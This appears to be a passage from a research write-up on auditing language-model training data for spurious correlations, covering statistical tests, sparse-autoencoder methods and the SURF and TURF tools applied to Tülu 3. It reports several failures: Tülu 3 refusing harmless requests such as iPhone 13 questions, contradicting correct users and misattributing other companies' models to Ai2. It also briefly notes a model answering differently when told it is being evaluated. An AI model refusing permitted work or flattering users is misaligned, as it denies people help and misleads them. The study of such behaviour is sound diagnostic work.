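Some of the remaining pairs will have high scores by luck, especially if the auditor counted only a sample of the data. A two-proportion test measures how surprising a difference would be if A and B were unrelated. Let p₁ be the frequency of B among the n₁ pairs with A, p₂ its frequency among the n₂ pairs without A, and p its frequency overall. Then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

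If A and B are unrelated, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of samples. In the example with 360 shared pairs, z is about 54. A chi-squared test compares the four inner cells of the table with the counts expected for unrelated concepts. For a two-by-two table, it is equivalent to the z test because its statistic is z squared. Both tests become unreliable when the expected counts are very small, and Fisher's exact test is the usual replacement.

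A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. Suppose a concept occurs in 10.0% of one dataset and 10.3% of another. With 1,000 texts in each, z is about 0.2. With a million in each, z is about 7, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the difference is still 0.3 percentage points. An effect size, such as the difference itself, does not grow with the amount of data. For preference data, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) report both an effect size and a test statistic in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using a Welch-type comparison that allows the two groups to have different variances. Their effect size divides the difference by the standard deviation, while their test statistic divides it by the standard error, which shrinks as examples are added. They also drop any latent that is active in fewer than 200 examples.

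Counting the entire mixture eliminates sampling error. The model trained on exactly those pairs, so a frequency of 36% is a fact about its training data, and a test can only help determine whether the process that produced the data tends to link A with B. Most audits, however, use samples. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of the 939,344 pairs in Tülu 3. A pattern that occurs in 1,000 pairs of the full dataset would appear about eleven times in a sample of that size, and one that occurs in 100 pairs would appear about once.

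### An earlier test for single words

Researchers were already testing datasets for accidental correlations before SAEs were available. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues tested whether single words gave away the label in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. Since the three labels are equally common, a word that carries no information should appear with each label a third of the time. For a word that occurs n times, and with a given label in a share p̂ of those cases, they calculated

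z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/n ], with p₀ = 1/3

They divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, a Bonferroni correction. At the corrected level, a word with 100 occurrences must appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as an artifact, while a word with 10,000 occurrences needs only about 36%.

Earlier studies ranked words by PMI, which would put words that occur only once at the top, so they had to add arbitrary frequency cut-offs. The z-test accounts for frequency directly, and it flagged many more words, including common ones such as "for" and "to", which appeared slightly too often in neutral pairs. These small deviations affected a model trained on SNLI. When Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs, its average probability for the associated label was between 7.9 and 14.7 points higher for words with high z-scores than for words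 with low ones. This is a reason not to discard every small effect, though a three-way classifier may pick up weak cues more readily than a chatbot.

*CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark of commonsense statements labeled plausible or implausible, later applied the same test to 3,852 words. It ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times and found 83 artifacts.

Instruction data has no fixed set of labels, so an auditor has no known expected frequency, such as one third, to compare with. The auditor has to estimate it from the data, as the two-proportion test does, and test every response concept as a possible "label".

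### Billions of comparisons

Testing many concepts also produces many false positives. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which 100 truly differ between two groups. Testing each at the 5% level flags about 495 of the other 9,900 by chance. Even if the tests find all 100 real differences, about 83% of the flagged concepts are false positives.

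Ignoring which concept comes from the prompt and which from the response reduces the 4.3 billion possible pairings of latents to about 2.1 billion. Testing 2.1 billion unrelated pairs at the 5% level would produce more than 100 million false alarms. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (a z of about 6.7), which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but will miss many weaker correlations.

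The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false positives but limits their share of the discoveries. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) × q, where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false positives the auditor will tolerate. The first k results count as discoveries. With 2.1 billion tests and q at 5%, a list of 100,000 discoveries would have a p-value cut-off of about 0.000002, and on average no more than 5,000 of them would be false.

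This guarantee requires the tests to be independent, or dependent in certain favorable ways. Latents are related to each other in complicated ways, and Carlson argues that this rules out methods that assume either. Carlson's procedure resamples the data to estimate how the tests depend on each other, and limits the probability of k or more false discoveries. It can handle about 10,000 concepts with only a few hundred texts, but the theory holds only for small k, and nobody has shown that it works for billions of pairs. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that preserve the relations among them but have no link to the outcome. A latent counts as a discovery only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

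Carlson also suggests a placebo check in which the researcher assigns texts to groups at random, so any difference found must be false. An auditor could easily adapt this to pairs of concepts by shuffling the responses among the prompts and recounting. Shuffling preserves the frequency of every concept and the relations within prompts and within responses, but it breaks the link between each prompt and its response. If 5,000 pairs have an NPMI above 0.6 in the real data and 4,000 do after shuffling, most of the pairs in the list are noise.

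A split-half check is simpler still. The auditor picks candidate pairs in one half of the data and measures them again in the other. The candidates' scores in the first half are too high on average, because the auditor picked them for scoring high, but the second half gives a fair estimate. The second half also needs a much milder correction for multiple testing, since the auditor tests perhaps 500 candidates instead of two billion pairs.

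These checks don't account for near-duplicates. In a set of 10,000 pairs, two concepts that occur only together pass the Bonferroni threshold with Fisher's exact test if they share at least three pairs, so the ten pairs with an NPMI of 1 would pass easily. But the test assumes that the pairs are independent. If one template produced all ten, they are closer to a single observation, and a random split will put some of them in each half. The auditor would have to remove near-duplicates first or keep all the texts from one template in the same half.

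### When the source explains the correlation

Two concepts can be strongly correlated across a mixture but unrelated within each source, as with formal wording and code in the earlier example. In this invented mixture, the first source is a set of math problems and the second is general chat. A is LaTeX in the prompt and B is a stock closing phrase in the response.

| | Pairs | Prompts with A | Frequency of B with A | Frequency of B without A |
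|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math source | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| Chat source | 9,000 | 900 | 1% | 1% |
| Whole mixture | 10,000 | 1,700 | 38% | 3% |

Within each source, the stock phrase is equally common whether or not the prompt contains LaTeX. In the whole mixture, however, the two are associated, with an NPMI of 0.53 and a z of about 47, because the math source makes up only a tenth of the pairs but supplies nearly half of the LaTeX prompts and 90% of the stock phrases. This association would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. It would also survive a split-half check, because both halves contain both sources.

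In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) address the same problem in social science. They cite a finding that mentions of national parks predict a politician's party. Public land is unevenly spread across the states, so the mentions reflect where politicians come from rather than a partisan view of parks. To correct for this, they compare texts within groups. They subtract each group's average from both the SAE features and the outcome, then give small groups more weight so that large ones don't dominate. They then select the best predictors with a regression that keeps only a few features.

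They tested this on two collections of summaries of US Congress bills, planting known differences in topic between them. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). When the relevant topics were rarest, the within-group method scored 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the same kind of regression without the adjustment. With balanced topics, the scores were 0.70 and 0.56. Within-group averages can fail if a difference runs in opposite directions in different groups, because the effects cancel. Only a version that estimated a separate effect for each group recovered such differences.

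In a training mixture, the groups can be the component datasets. An auditor can calculate the frequency of B with and without A in each component, then average the differences. But a correlation that disappears within components can still be harmful. A social scientist would control for the politician's home state as a nuisance variable, whereas the model trains on the merged data without source labels. It can learn to use LaTeX as a cue for the stock phrase because the sources differ. The chunky post-training that Murray and colleagues describe consists largely of such cases.

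Comparing frequencies within each source gives a better guess at the trigger. In the invented mixture, LaTeX is only one of many features that distinguish the math source, and the model could be responding to any of them or to several at once. If A still predicts B within a single source, A itself becomes a stronger candidate. When every prompt in a source contains A, this comparison is impossible, and only experiments on the trained model can separate the possible triggers.

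### Steps missing from the published procedure

Jiang and colleagues use frequency differences, NPMI, the label filters and, in one study, a minimum frequency. They report no significance tests for the differences or correlations, no correction for multiple comparisons, no split-half check and no comparison within sources. Carlson describes their analysis as "purely descriptive".

The relabeling and the checks with a language-model judge correct for bad labels but not for chance, because the judge works on the same texts that suggested the hypothesis. A difference between datasets counted as valid if the judged frequencies differed by more than 1 percentage point. In a set of 1,000 responses, chance can easily produce a difference of just over ten responses, which is enough to pass. The largest differences, of 20 to 50 points, are far above this threshold.

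The missing statistics are tolerable when the goal is to find candidates, because a false alarm wastes some reading time and the next step in an audit is to test the trained model anyway. The link found in Tülu 3 between mathematical prompts and responses that express hope was tested this way. The statistics matter more for claims about how common spurious correlations are, since a raw count of high-scoring pairs mixes real links with noise.

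### Recovering planted correlations

The clearest evidence that the method works comes from correlations the team planted. They had a language model write ten texts of a given kind and mixed them into 990 texts from the Pile. One kind was Croatian text full of emojis, another discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and the third gave conservative opinions on the economy in an academic tone, which links economics to both a style and a political slant. The SAE method recovered all of these correlations among the pairs with high NPMI and dissimilar labels.

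For comparison, the team gave all 1,000 texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features. They repeated this ten times with the texts in a different order. Unlike NPMI, the model's results depended on the order. It found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible.

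A larger test used 10,000 texts. These didn't fit in the language model's context window, so the model processed them in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which the model reported each correlation.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
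| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 1%, a batch contained about ten Croatian texts with emojis, and the model still missed the pattern nine times out of ten. Once 0.5% of the texts were planted, it found every correlation in at least one batch, so pooling the results from all batches would have helped, though it would have produced a longer list to check. With a stricter NPMI cut-off of 0.8, the SAE method again found the planted correlations, which made up a larger share of its candidates as the number of planted texts rose.

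The team found the relevant pairs by searching the labels for keywords such as "croatian" and "emoji". This step would be harder in a real audit, because the auditor wouldn't know which keywords to search for and would have to notice the relevant pair in a list full of meaningless ones.

### Checking correlations in real text

The team then searched 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. They relabeled the latents in each high-scoring pair, had a judge mark which texts contained each concept, and recalculated NPMI from these judgments. These scores were generally higher than those for pairs suggested by a language model or by a topic model with 100 topics. Most of the randomly chosen SAE pairs they checked had low scores, so the ranking does help find concepts that occur together.

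The comparison somewhat favors the SAE method, which reported only pairs that already had a high NPMI, while the language model had no counts to use in choosing its pairs. The judge also labeled 1,000 of the same 5,000 texts, so a score that was high by chance would have stayed partly inflated. Labeling texts not used to select the pairs would have avoided this.

Among the comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, and the judge confirmed most of these links. In the Pile, questions and answers occurred with software in Stack Exchange discussions, and biographies occurred with category labels in Wikipedia articles, so both links reflect the source of the texts. The language model also found the software link, which had a verified NPMI of 0.83. The pairs it suggested for the comments varied more. Informal language and personal opinion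 also scored 0.83, but criticism of the media and discussion of Russian interference in elections never occurred together in the judged texts.

### Diffing against known and unknown answers

The SAE method had less of an advantage in tests of dataset diffing. In the earlier comparison, it was about level with GPT-5 at recovering tones and worse at recovering film genres. This was despite scoring that favored the SAE method, which submitted its top five latents to a scorer that was instructed to use the closest match, while GPT-5 gave a single sentence. Some of the top latents matched the tone exactly, such as "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns" for a casual tone. For an imaginative tone, the top latent was about groups gathering to share stories and scored 0.

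The SAE method did better when comparing many models at once. The team looked for what set Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro apart from nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. The method's top result for Gemini was that responses open with a confident or enthusiastic offer to help, such as "Of course!". The judge found such openings 50.9 points more often in Gemini's responses than in the next model's. A language model that listed differences prompt by prompt and then clustered them found "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring" opening remarks. This vaguer description fit Gemini's responses only 13.1 points more often than the next model's. Summarizing the differences instead of clustering them missed the opening remarks and found a 7.6-point difference in the use of analogies.

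For Grok-4, however, the clustering method found nearly the same top result as the SAE method, that responses end by inviting further interaction (46.1 points against 46.3). The methods also gave similar results when the team compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's normal answers to coding problems with its answers when told it was being evaluated. The largest difference each method found was 23.4 points for the SAE method, 20.0 for clustering and 17.1 for summarizing. In comparisons of only two sets of responses, the SAE method's hypotheses covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the target's distinctive responses. Its remaining advantage there was that it used fewer tokens, about two to eight times fewer than the language-model methods over all the comparisons.

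## One correlation followed from dataset to retrained model: "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3

Many of the math solutions in the Tülu 3 SFT data contain the sentence "I hope it is correct", and Tülu 3 learned to end its own solutions with it. The habit does little harm, but researchers have studied it at every step of an audit. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports the correlation in the data and then in the trained model, and Murray and colleagues retrained models to test whether the data caused the habit.

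### From "hope" to an exact phrase

In their sample of 10,000 pairs from Tülu 3, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for math, lists and LaTeX in the prompt correlated with latents for hope in the response. The labels didn't explain the correlation, so the team read the pairs on which both kinds of latent were active. They found math problems whose responses contained the words "I hope it is correct".

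Nick and Lily say in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* that a person has to read the examples behind any high-scoring pair. Here, reading them also made the finding much more precise by narrowing the concept "hope", which a judge has to recognize, to the five-word string "I hope it is correct", which a text search can count.

The language model that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison did not find the link. The team published a random sample of 20 of the model's 100 suggestions. Three are about math problems, but they describe how the solution proceeds (step by step, or with Python libraries such as SymPy) rather than how it ends.

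The phrase was common enough for the language model to detect. Murray and colleagues report the pattern in more than 100,000 examples, over a tenth of the full mixture, so each batch of 1,000 pairs given to the model would have contained about a hundred on average. But a polite closing sentence probably looks unremarkable in any one response.

A much simpler method, listing the most common final sentences in the responses, would also have shown this one near the top. The SAE's advantage is that nobody had to think of checking final sentences, but this case is weak evidence that auditors need an SAE to find stock phrases.

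### Five candidate triggers

It was still unclear what triggered the phrase. Math, lists and LaTeX often appear together, so all three links could reflect a single kind of prompt. Jiang and colleagues compared splits of the dataset to find what distinguished the prompts that led to the phrase, and identified five possible triggers. One of the features they went on to test, a character in the problem, was not among the first three links. They then checked the 10,000 samples and confirmed that the math prompts with the phrase in their responses had these features.

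This invented prompt shows why the data alone could not identify the trigger: "Maya sells n loaves a day. 1. Write her weekly income as a function of n. 2. Find the n at which she breaks even." With its formulas in LaTeX, the prompt has mathematical content, special notation, a numbered list, more than one question and a named character. If thousands of prompts share these features and nearly all of their responses end with "I hope it is correct", each feature predicts the phrase about equally well.

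### New prompts for the trained model

To separate the candidates, Jiang and colleagues needed prompts that break up the usual combination. They had a language model write new homework problems according to two settings. The first controlled the structure, with three options:

- two or three numbered subproblems
- a single question
- a single question that presents its information as a list

The second setting controlled whether a problem had a scenario with a named person, a scenario with an unnamed person, or no scenario. Together the settings gave nine kinds of prompt for each type of question.

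The single question with a list is a control because it has the layout of a multi-part problem but asks for only one answer. If it triggered the phrase as often as real multi-part problems did, the layout would be enough to trigger it. Similarly, the case with an unnamed person tests whether the trigger requires a name or only a story with someone in it.

The team gave the new prompts to Tülu 3 and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the base model behind the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Only Tülu 3 used the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and a character.

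Coding prompts of intermediate difficulty also triggered the phrase when they had several parts and a character. Single-part questions without a character triggered it less. If the model had learned to associate the phrase only with math problems, it would not have used it for coding questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 had also learned to associate the phrase with lists and characters.

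This conclusion is reasonable, but those two kinds of prompt differ both in whether they include a character and in whether they have several parts. Prompts with only one of these features would show how much each contributes. An auditor should also search the mixture's coding responses for the phrase. If some contain it, the model may be repeating what it saw in coding examples, and the phrase would have spread less from math than it appears.

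Other evidence makes the character's role more plausible. Murray and colleagues found that including a character's backstory in the prompt made Tülu 3 models of several sizes more likely to use a particular format for math solutions.

### The same phrase, traced from the model's answers

Murray and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from the model's behaviour back to the data. They noted that Tülu 3 often ends math solutions with "I hope it is correct" and looked for what the prompts behind similar training responses had in common. The common feature was a pair of connected math problems, labelled either "1." and "2." or "Role A" and "Role B".

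Their paper cites the work of Jiang and colleagues as a complementary approach, so they may already have known about the phrase. Their counts and training runs are still new evidence. Both teams reached the same main finding, that problems with more than one part trigger the phrase.

In the data, the phrase appears in 93% of responses to prompts that contain "1." and "2." This figure alone can't identify the trigger, because single-part problems from the same source might be answered with the phrase just as often. The new prompts from Jiang and colleagues are more informative because they show that the trained model responds differently when the structure and the character change.

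### Retraining with and without the phrase

To test whether the SFT data caused this behavior, Murray and colleagues trained models on different versions of it. They copied the two-part math examples and deleted only the phrase from the responses in the copy. They then independently varied the number of original examples with the phrase and the number of edited examples without it. After training, they gave each model two-part math problems and measured how often the phrase appeared.

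Models that had never seen the phrase in SFT never used it. How often the other models used it depended on both amounts. Murray and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 learns a probability of using the phrase.

This is what the SFT objective should produce. Let q be the share of training responses that include the phrase after a certain kind of prompt, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to it. If we treat the phrase as a single yes-or-no choice, the average loss is

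L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = q. A model that minimizes this loss therefore uses the phrase as often as the training data does. With q at 93%, it would end about 93% of its answers to such prompts with the phrase.

The table shows what exact matching would predict for a small grid. The amounts are invented and are not those of the experiment.

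| Edited examples without the phrase | No examples with the phrase | 1,000 with the phrase | 3,000 with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no prediction | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 25% | 50% |

A grid is more informative than a single comparison between the full data and the data without the phrase. If only the number of examples with the phrase mattered, the rate would be the same down each column. If only the share mattered, the cell with 1,000 of each kind would match the cell with 3,000 of each. Real models won't follow the table exactly, because they also generalize from other math data and don't fit rare patterns perfectly. A consistent trend across the grid is also less likely to be due to chance than a change after a single run.

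### Why the phrase did not come from pretraining

Murray and colleagues conclude that the habit does not come from pretraining, because no model trained without the phrase used it. The base model could have picked it up from web text, where many people write that they hope their answer is correct. But every model in the grid starts with what the base model learned, so if pretraining were enough to produce the habit, at least some of the models trained without the phrase should have used it.

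Training on thousands of two-part problems with the phrase deleted teaches a model to end its solutions in another way, which could suppress a habit the base model already had. The cleanest test is therefore a model trained on neither the original nor the edited examples, which corresponds to the "no prediction" cell in the table. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a rough substitute because it has the same pretraining but different post-training, and it never used the phrase. Meta's post-training might also have removed the habit, but it would be a strange coincidence for two unrelated training sets to remove the same five words.

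Pretraining may still have made the phrase easier to learn, since it is ordinary English. The experiment shows only that the SFT examples were needed for the behavior to appear.

It doesn't identify what triggers the phrase, however. Murray and colleagues changed the responses but kept the prompts, and tested the models on two-part math problems. They did not retrain on data in which the phrase follows only single-part problems, or only problems without a character. The evidence for the character's role and for the spread to coding comes from new prompts that Jiang and colleagues gave the trained model.

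The habit evidently survived the later training stages, since the released Tülu 3 still has it. The reinforcement learning stage was unlikely to remove it, because Lambert and colleagues reward a math response when its answer is correct, and a closing sentence doesn't change the answer.

### Did the developers intend it?

Jiang and colleagues traced the phrase to the Tülu 3 paper, where it was part of a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data. The most likely source is the persona math data, since no other math component is large enough to contain 100,000 examples. Its problems were based on character sketches, which would also explain why so many of the problems include a character.

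The developers therefore asked for the phrase in the training data. They may have included it because a fixed ending can help a program find the final answer. Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the developers also wanted Tülu 3 to learn the phrase, but Murray and colleagues call the behaviour "completely spurious".

A developer might accept a standard ending for every math solution. It is much harder to believe that anyone wanted the ending to depend on whether the problem has several parts and a character, or to appear after coding questions. Judged by developer intent, that dependence is spurious even if the phrase itself is not.

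"I hope it is correct" could also mislead users slightly, because they may take it as a sign that the model is less sure than usual. The model learned the phrase from a formatting rule that applied to easy and difficult problems alike, so it is probably a very weak indicator of whether the answer is right.

Dolci reuses the persona math prompts, so if the Olmo team kept the old responses, Dolci will contain the phrase too. A text search would settle this in minutes.

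### Why this case was easy to confirm

Murray and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because it doesn't affect the model's performance, which makes it easier to study. The wording is also fixed, so a program can detect the phrase without the errors a language-model judge would add. The examples are common enough that a sample of about 1% of the mixture contained plenty of them.

The comparison model never used the phrase, so detecting a trigger takes far fewer prompts. Suppose a trigger raises the rate of a behaviour by 10 percentage points. If the behaviour never occurs otherwise, about 80 prompts with the trigger and 80 without it give a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. If the behaviour already occurs in half of all responses, as an enthusiastic tone might, the same test needs nearly 400 prompts in each group.

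The phrase is also unusually easy to remove. It comes after the solution, so deleting it leaves the reasoning and the answer intact, and any difference between the trained models must come from those few words. Most spurious correlations are harder to isolate. To remove an unwarranted refusal or an academic tone from a training example, a researcher has to rewrite the response, which also changes its length, vocabulary and content.

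## Tracing unwanted behaviour in Tülu 3 back to its training data

An auditor can also start with a bad response and trace it back to the training examples behind it. Murray and colleagues built two tools for this: SURF, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, and TURF, which looks for training data that could explain one of the resulting responses. This approach avoids spending time on correlations the model never learned, but it misses any correlation whose effects the search doesn't find.

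### Finding the bad responses

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) needs only a way to send prompts to a model and a written rubric, such as one that forbids contradicting a user who is right. It uses short descriptions of prompts, called attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each fitting up to five randomly drawn attributes. The target model answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds. For each attribute, it adds up the scores of the kept prompts that used it, and in the next round it draws attributes in proportion to these totals. The search therefore moves towards combinations of attributes that cause failures. A run lasts up to about 20 rounds, and the team usually starts 15 runs in parallel because each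 tends to settle on a different kind of failure.

The attributes came from the prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT data, so the search is well suited to finding triggers in that mixture. Among the 75 final prompts for each rubric, Tülu 3 refused a harmless request in 97%, contradicted a correct user in 85%, wrote unneeded code in 47% and added misplaced math in 13%. SURF selects the worst prompts it can find, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. But the failures did not depend on exact wording. In nine experiments, the team made 20 variants of each of the top 45 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each variant. The average failure rate was mostly in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts.

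### How TURF looks for a source

To prepare the SFT data for TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), a language model writes ten attributes of each prompt ("uses formal vocabulary") and ten of each response ("provides code examples"). The data contains 939,344 prompt-response pairs, so this produces about 9.4 million attributes of each kind. The team computes a dense embedding of each attribute, and k-means clustering sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. The response attributes stay ungrouped. The team had also tried embedding whole prompts, but that made it hard to separate a prompt's topic from its wording.

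Given a prompt and a bad response to it, TURF goes through five steps:

1. A first judge, which doesn't see the rubric, writes ten attributes of the response.
2. A second judge, which does see the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the violation. Each of these is a "crux".
3. For each crux, TURF retrieves the 1,000 response attributes in the training data with the most similar embeddings.
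4. It looks up the prompts that go with these responses and counts how often each prompt cluster appears among them. This is the cluster's hit count.
5. A language model writes ten attributes of the failing prompt, and TURF assigns each to its nearest cluster. The attribute whose cluster has the highest hit count is the suspected trigger.

The first judge works without the rubric because a single judge given the rubric tended to restate the rule. An attribute like "didn't follow instructions" describes the failure but is useless for searching the training data, where the prompt may have asked for the same behaviour.

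Murray and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Explain mergesort in 10 words or less, no code", which a model answers at length and with code. Among the 1,000 retrieved training examples, the cluster for prompts that mention a programming concept had 847 hits, the cluster for Python had 312, and the cluster for Korean prompts had 3. Each prompt has ten attributes, so it can count toward several clusters. The failing prompt mentions a programming concept but not Python, so the programming concept is the suspected trigger. The model may have learned to answer all such prompts with code, even when the user rules it out.

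Unlike a sparse autoencoder, TURF has no fixed dictionary, so it can identify any property that a language model can describe. However, it records only ten properties per text, so it can't find a trigger that the language model leaves out, such as a double space or a missing question mark.

If the unwanted behaviour is a fixed piece of text, an exact search is simpler. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes OLMoTrace, an Ai2 tool that finds long passages of a response that occur word for word in the training data. One 13-billion-parameter Ai2 model output August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples containing the later date, and Ai2 then removed text with cutoff dates from the post-training data of its 32-billion-parameter model. Exact search would help little when a model answers a request for travel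 advice with code, because the code may not appear in the training data and is unusual only as a response to that prompt.

### Formal prompts, code and the missing baseline

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to a crux about extensive code examples in the response. Of the 1,000 hits, 831 were in the cluster "The query employs highly formal and elaborate vocabulary".

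Whether 831 is a lot depends on how common such prompts are in the whole mixture, and Murray and colleagues report no baseline frequency for this or any other cluster. If h is a cluster's hit count and f is the share of all training prompts that belong to the cluster, then chance alone would give about 1,000 × f hits, and the useful figure is the ratio

h / (1,000 × f)

In the invented example below, a model has answered a formally worded question about Reykjavik with code.

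| Attribute of the failing prompt | Hits | Share of all prompts | Hits expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in English | 940 | 90% | 900 | 1.04 |
| Uses formal vocabulary | 600 | 5% | 50 | 12 |
| Mentions Reykjavik | 3 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 30 |

TURF would identify English as the trigger because it has the most hits, although English is barely more common among the retrieved prompts than elsewhere. Ranking by the ratio corrects this but puts Reykjavik first based on only three hits. NPMI also favours rare concepts, so an auditor would want a minimum hit count as well. The problem may be milder in practice than in the table, since a language model limited to ten attributes per prompt will often list what is distinctive and leave out what nearly all prompts share.

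The association for the formal prompts is almost certainly real, but its strength is unknown. For chance alone to produce 831 hits, the cluster would have to cover roughly 83% of the mixture, or about 780,000 prompts, while the average cluster has about 376 attributes. It is hard to believe that five out of six prompts in Tülu 3 use highly formal and elaborate vocabulary.

Word counts give a better measure of how strong the association is. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these occurrences are in Evol CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset that supplies 11% of the prompts. That is about 16 occurrences per 1,000 prompts in Evol CodeAlpaca and 0.4 per 1,000 in the rest of the mixture, a ratio of about 44. But almost none of these coding prompts contain the word, so it is probably just one sign of the formal style that the model responds to.

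Even with a baseline, a hit count estimates the share of responses with code that follow a formal prompt, not the share of formal prompts that lead to code. The 1,000 retrieved attributes are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Evol CodeAlpaca alone has over 100,000 responses, and those with descriptions closest to the crux may share a style that other coding examples lack. An auditor can avoid both problems by labelling a random sample of the mixture for both the suspected trigger and the crux, then comparing frequencies in the usual way.

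It would also be useful to run a placebo check on TURF by repeating the retrieval with randomly chosen response attributes. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) ran a comparable check on a different kind of attribution method. It used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tested whether gradient-based methods, which compare how training examples would change the model's weights, could find the responsible training responses. These methods did far better than chance, but so did a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour. The control scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best real method in two of three training runs. If formal vocabulary also came out near the top for TURF's random attributes, we could learn little about code from its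 831 hits.

### False claims about other models

Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other organizations' language models. TURF links this to prompts that ask who created an AI model, with 212 hits for responses that credit Ai2, compared with 831 for formal vocabulary. Murray and colleagues attribute the lower count to the mixture having only 220 prompts that teach the model about its identity. Those prompts make up 0.02% of the data, so 1,000 random draws would include about 0.2 of them. Relative to chance, this link may well be much stronger than the one for formal vocabulary.

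The number of distinct examples is smaller still. Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets* page shows 24 short exchanges, repeated many times. Several have little to do with identity, including "Hello", a blank message and a question about the model's favourite drink. Only nine of the 24 responses describe an AI system as Ai2's work. With about nine copies of each, they make up roughly 80 training pairs, so many of the 212 hits are probably different attributes of the same response or of its copies.

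In one of the exchanges, the user asks "Are you ChatGPT?", and the assistant answers no and names Ai2 as its creator. This puts another company's product next to Ai2's name, which could encourage the confusion. Another exchange correctly states that OpenAI developed ChatGPT, but a single counterexample, even repeated, was evidently not enough to teach the model where the pattern stops. Ignorance is a less likely explanation, at least for Claude, because Anthropic announced Claude in March 2023 and Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

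Adding questions about other models, with correct answers, would be a more sensible fix than deleting these examples, because a chatbot should be able to say who made it.

### Refusals about a phone and unwanted fiction

Murray and colleagues traced some behaviours without TURF. Using SURF, they found that Tülu 3 refuses various harmless questions about the iPhone 13. They then searched the SFT data for the phone's name and found several responses that decline to give technical details about it. The phone came out in 2021, well before the base model's cutoff, so the base model's training data probably included a good deal about it. They conclude that Tülu 3 learned to refuse questions about the iPhone 13 instead of requests for confidential information.

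A few examples can have this much effect if almost nothing else in the data concerns the same subject. The explanation therefore depends on how many helpful answers about the iPhone 13 the mixture contains. If there are none, every example about the phone that the model saw during SFT favoured refusal, but the explanation is much less convincing if there are hundreds.

Tülu 3 learned to answer some short, simple questions with unwanted stories because its SFT data contains many such pairs. In one, the prompt asks how to ignite a child's passion for reading, and the response is a story that begins "Title: Alex's Literary Adventure". On the examples the team tested, the model responded with a story about 8% of the time at temperature 1, which leaves the randomness of its output unchanged.

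The fiction pairs are bad data. Nobody meant to teach any version of this behaviour, and removing the pairs should do no harm. The formal coding prompts are different because they may all be good examples, and the unwanted link comes from the lack of formal prompts elsewhere in the mixture.

### Changing only the surface of a prompt

Murray and colleagues test a suspected trigger on the trained model by adding it to existing questions without changing their meaning. For example, they noticed that Tülu 3 gives very short answers in some languages with little training data, so they translated simple English questions into Malay. When asked in English how many planets there are, the model named all eight and explained the status of Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number.

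Two of these tests also measured accuracy. The first concerned NuminaMath-TIR, which makes up 6.8% of the SFT mixture. About 65% of its responses use sympy, a Python library for symbolic math, and 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other math sets. Given the sizes of these sets, about 99% of the math prompts with LaTeX must come from NuminaMath-TIR, so LaTeX is an excellent clue that a problem belongs to the set where most responses use sympy. The 0.07% is surprisingly low, given that Jiang and colleagues linked LaTeX prompts to the phrase "I hope it is correct", which probably comes from another math set. The two teams may have counted different kinds of notation.

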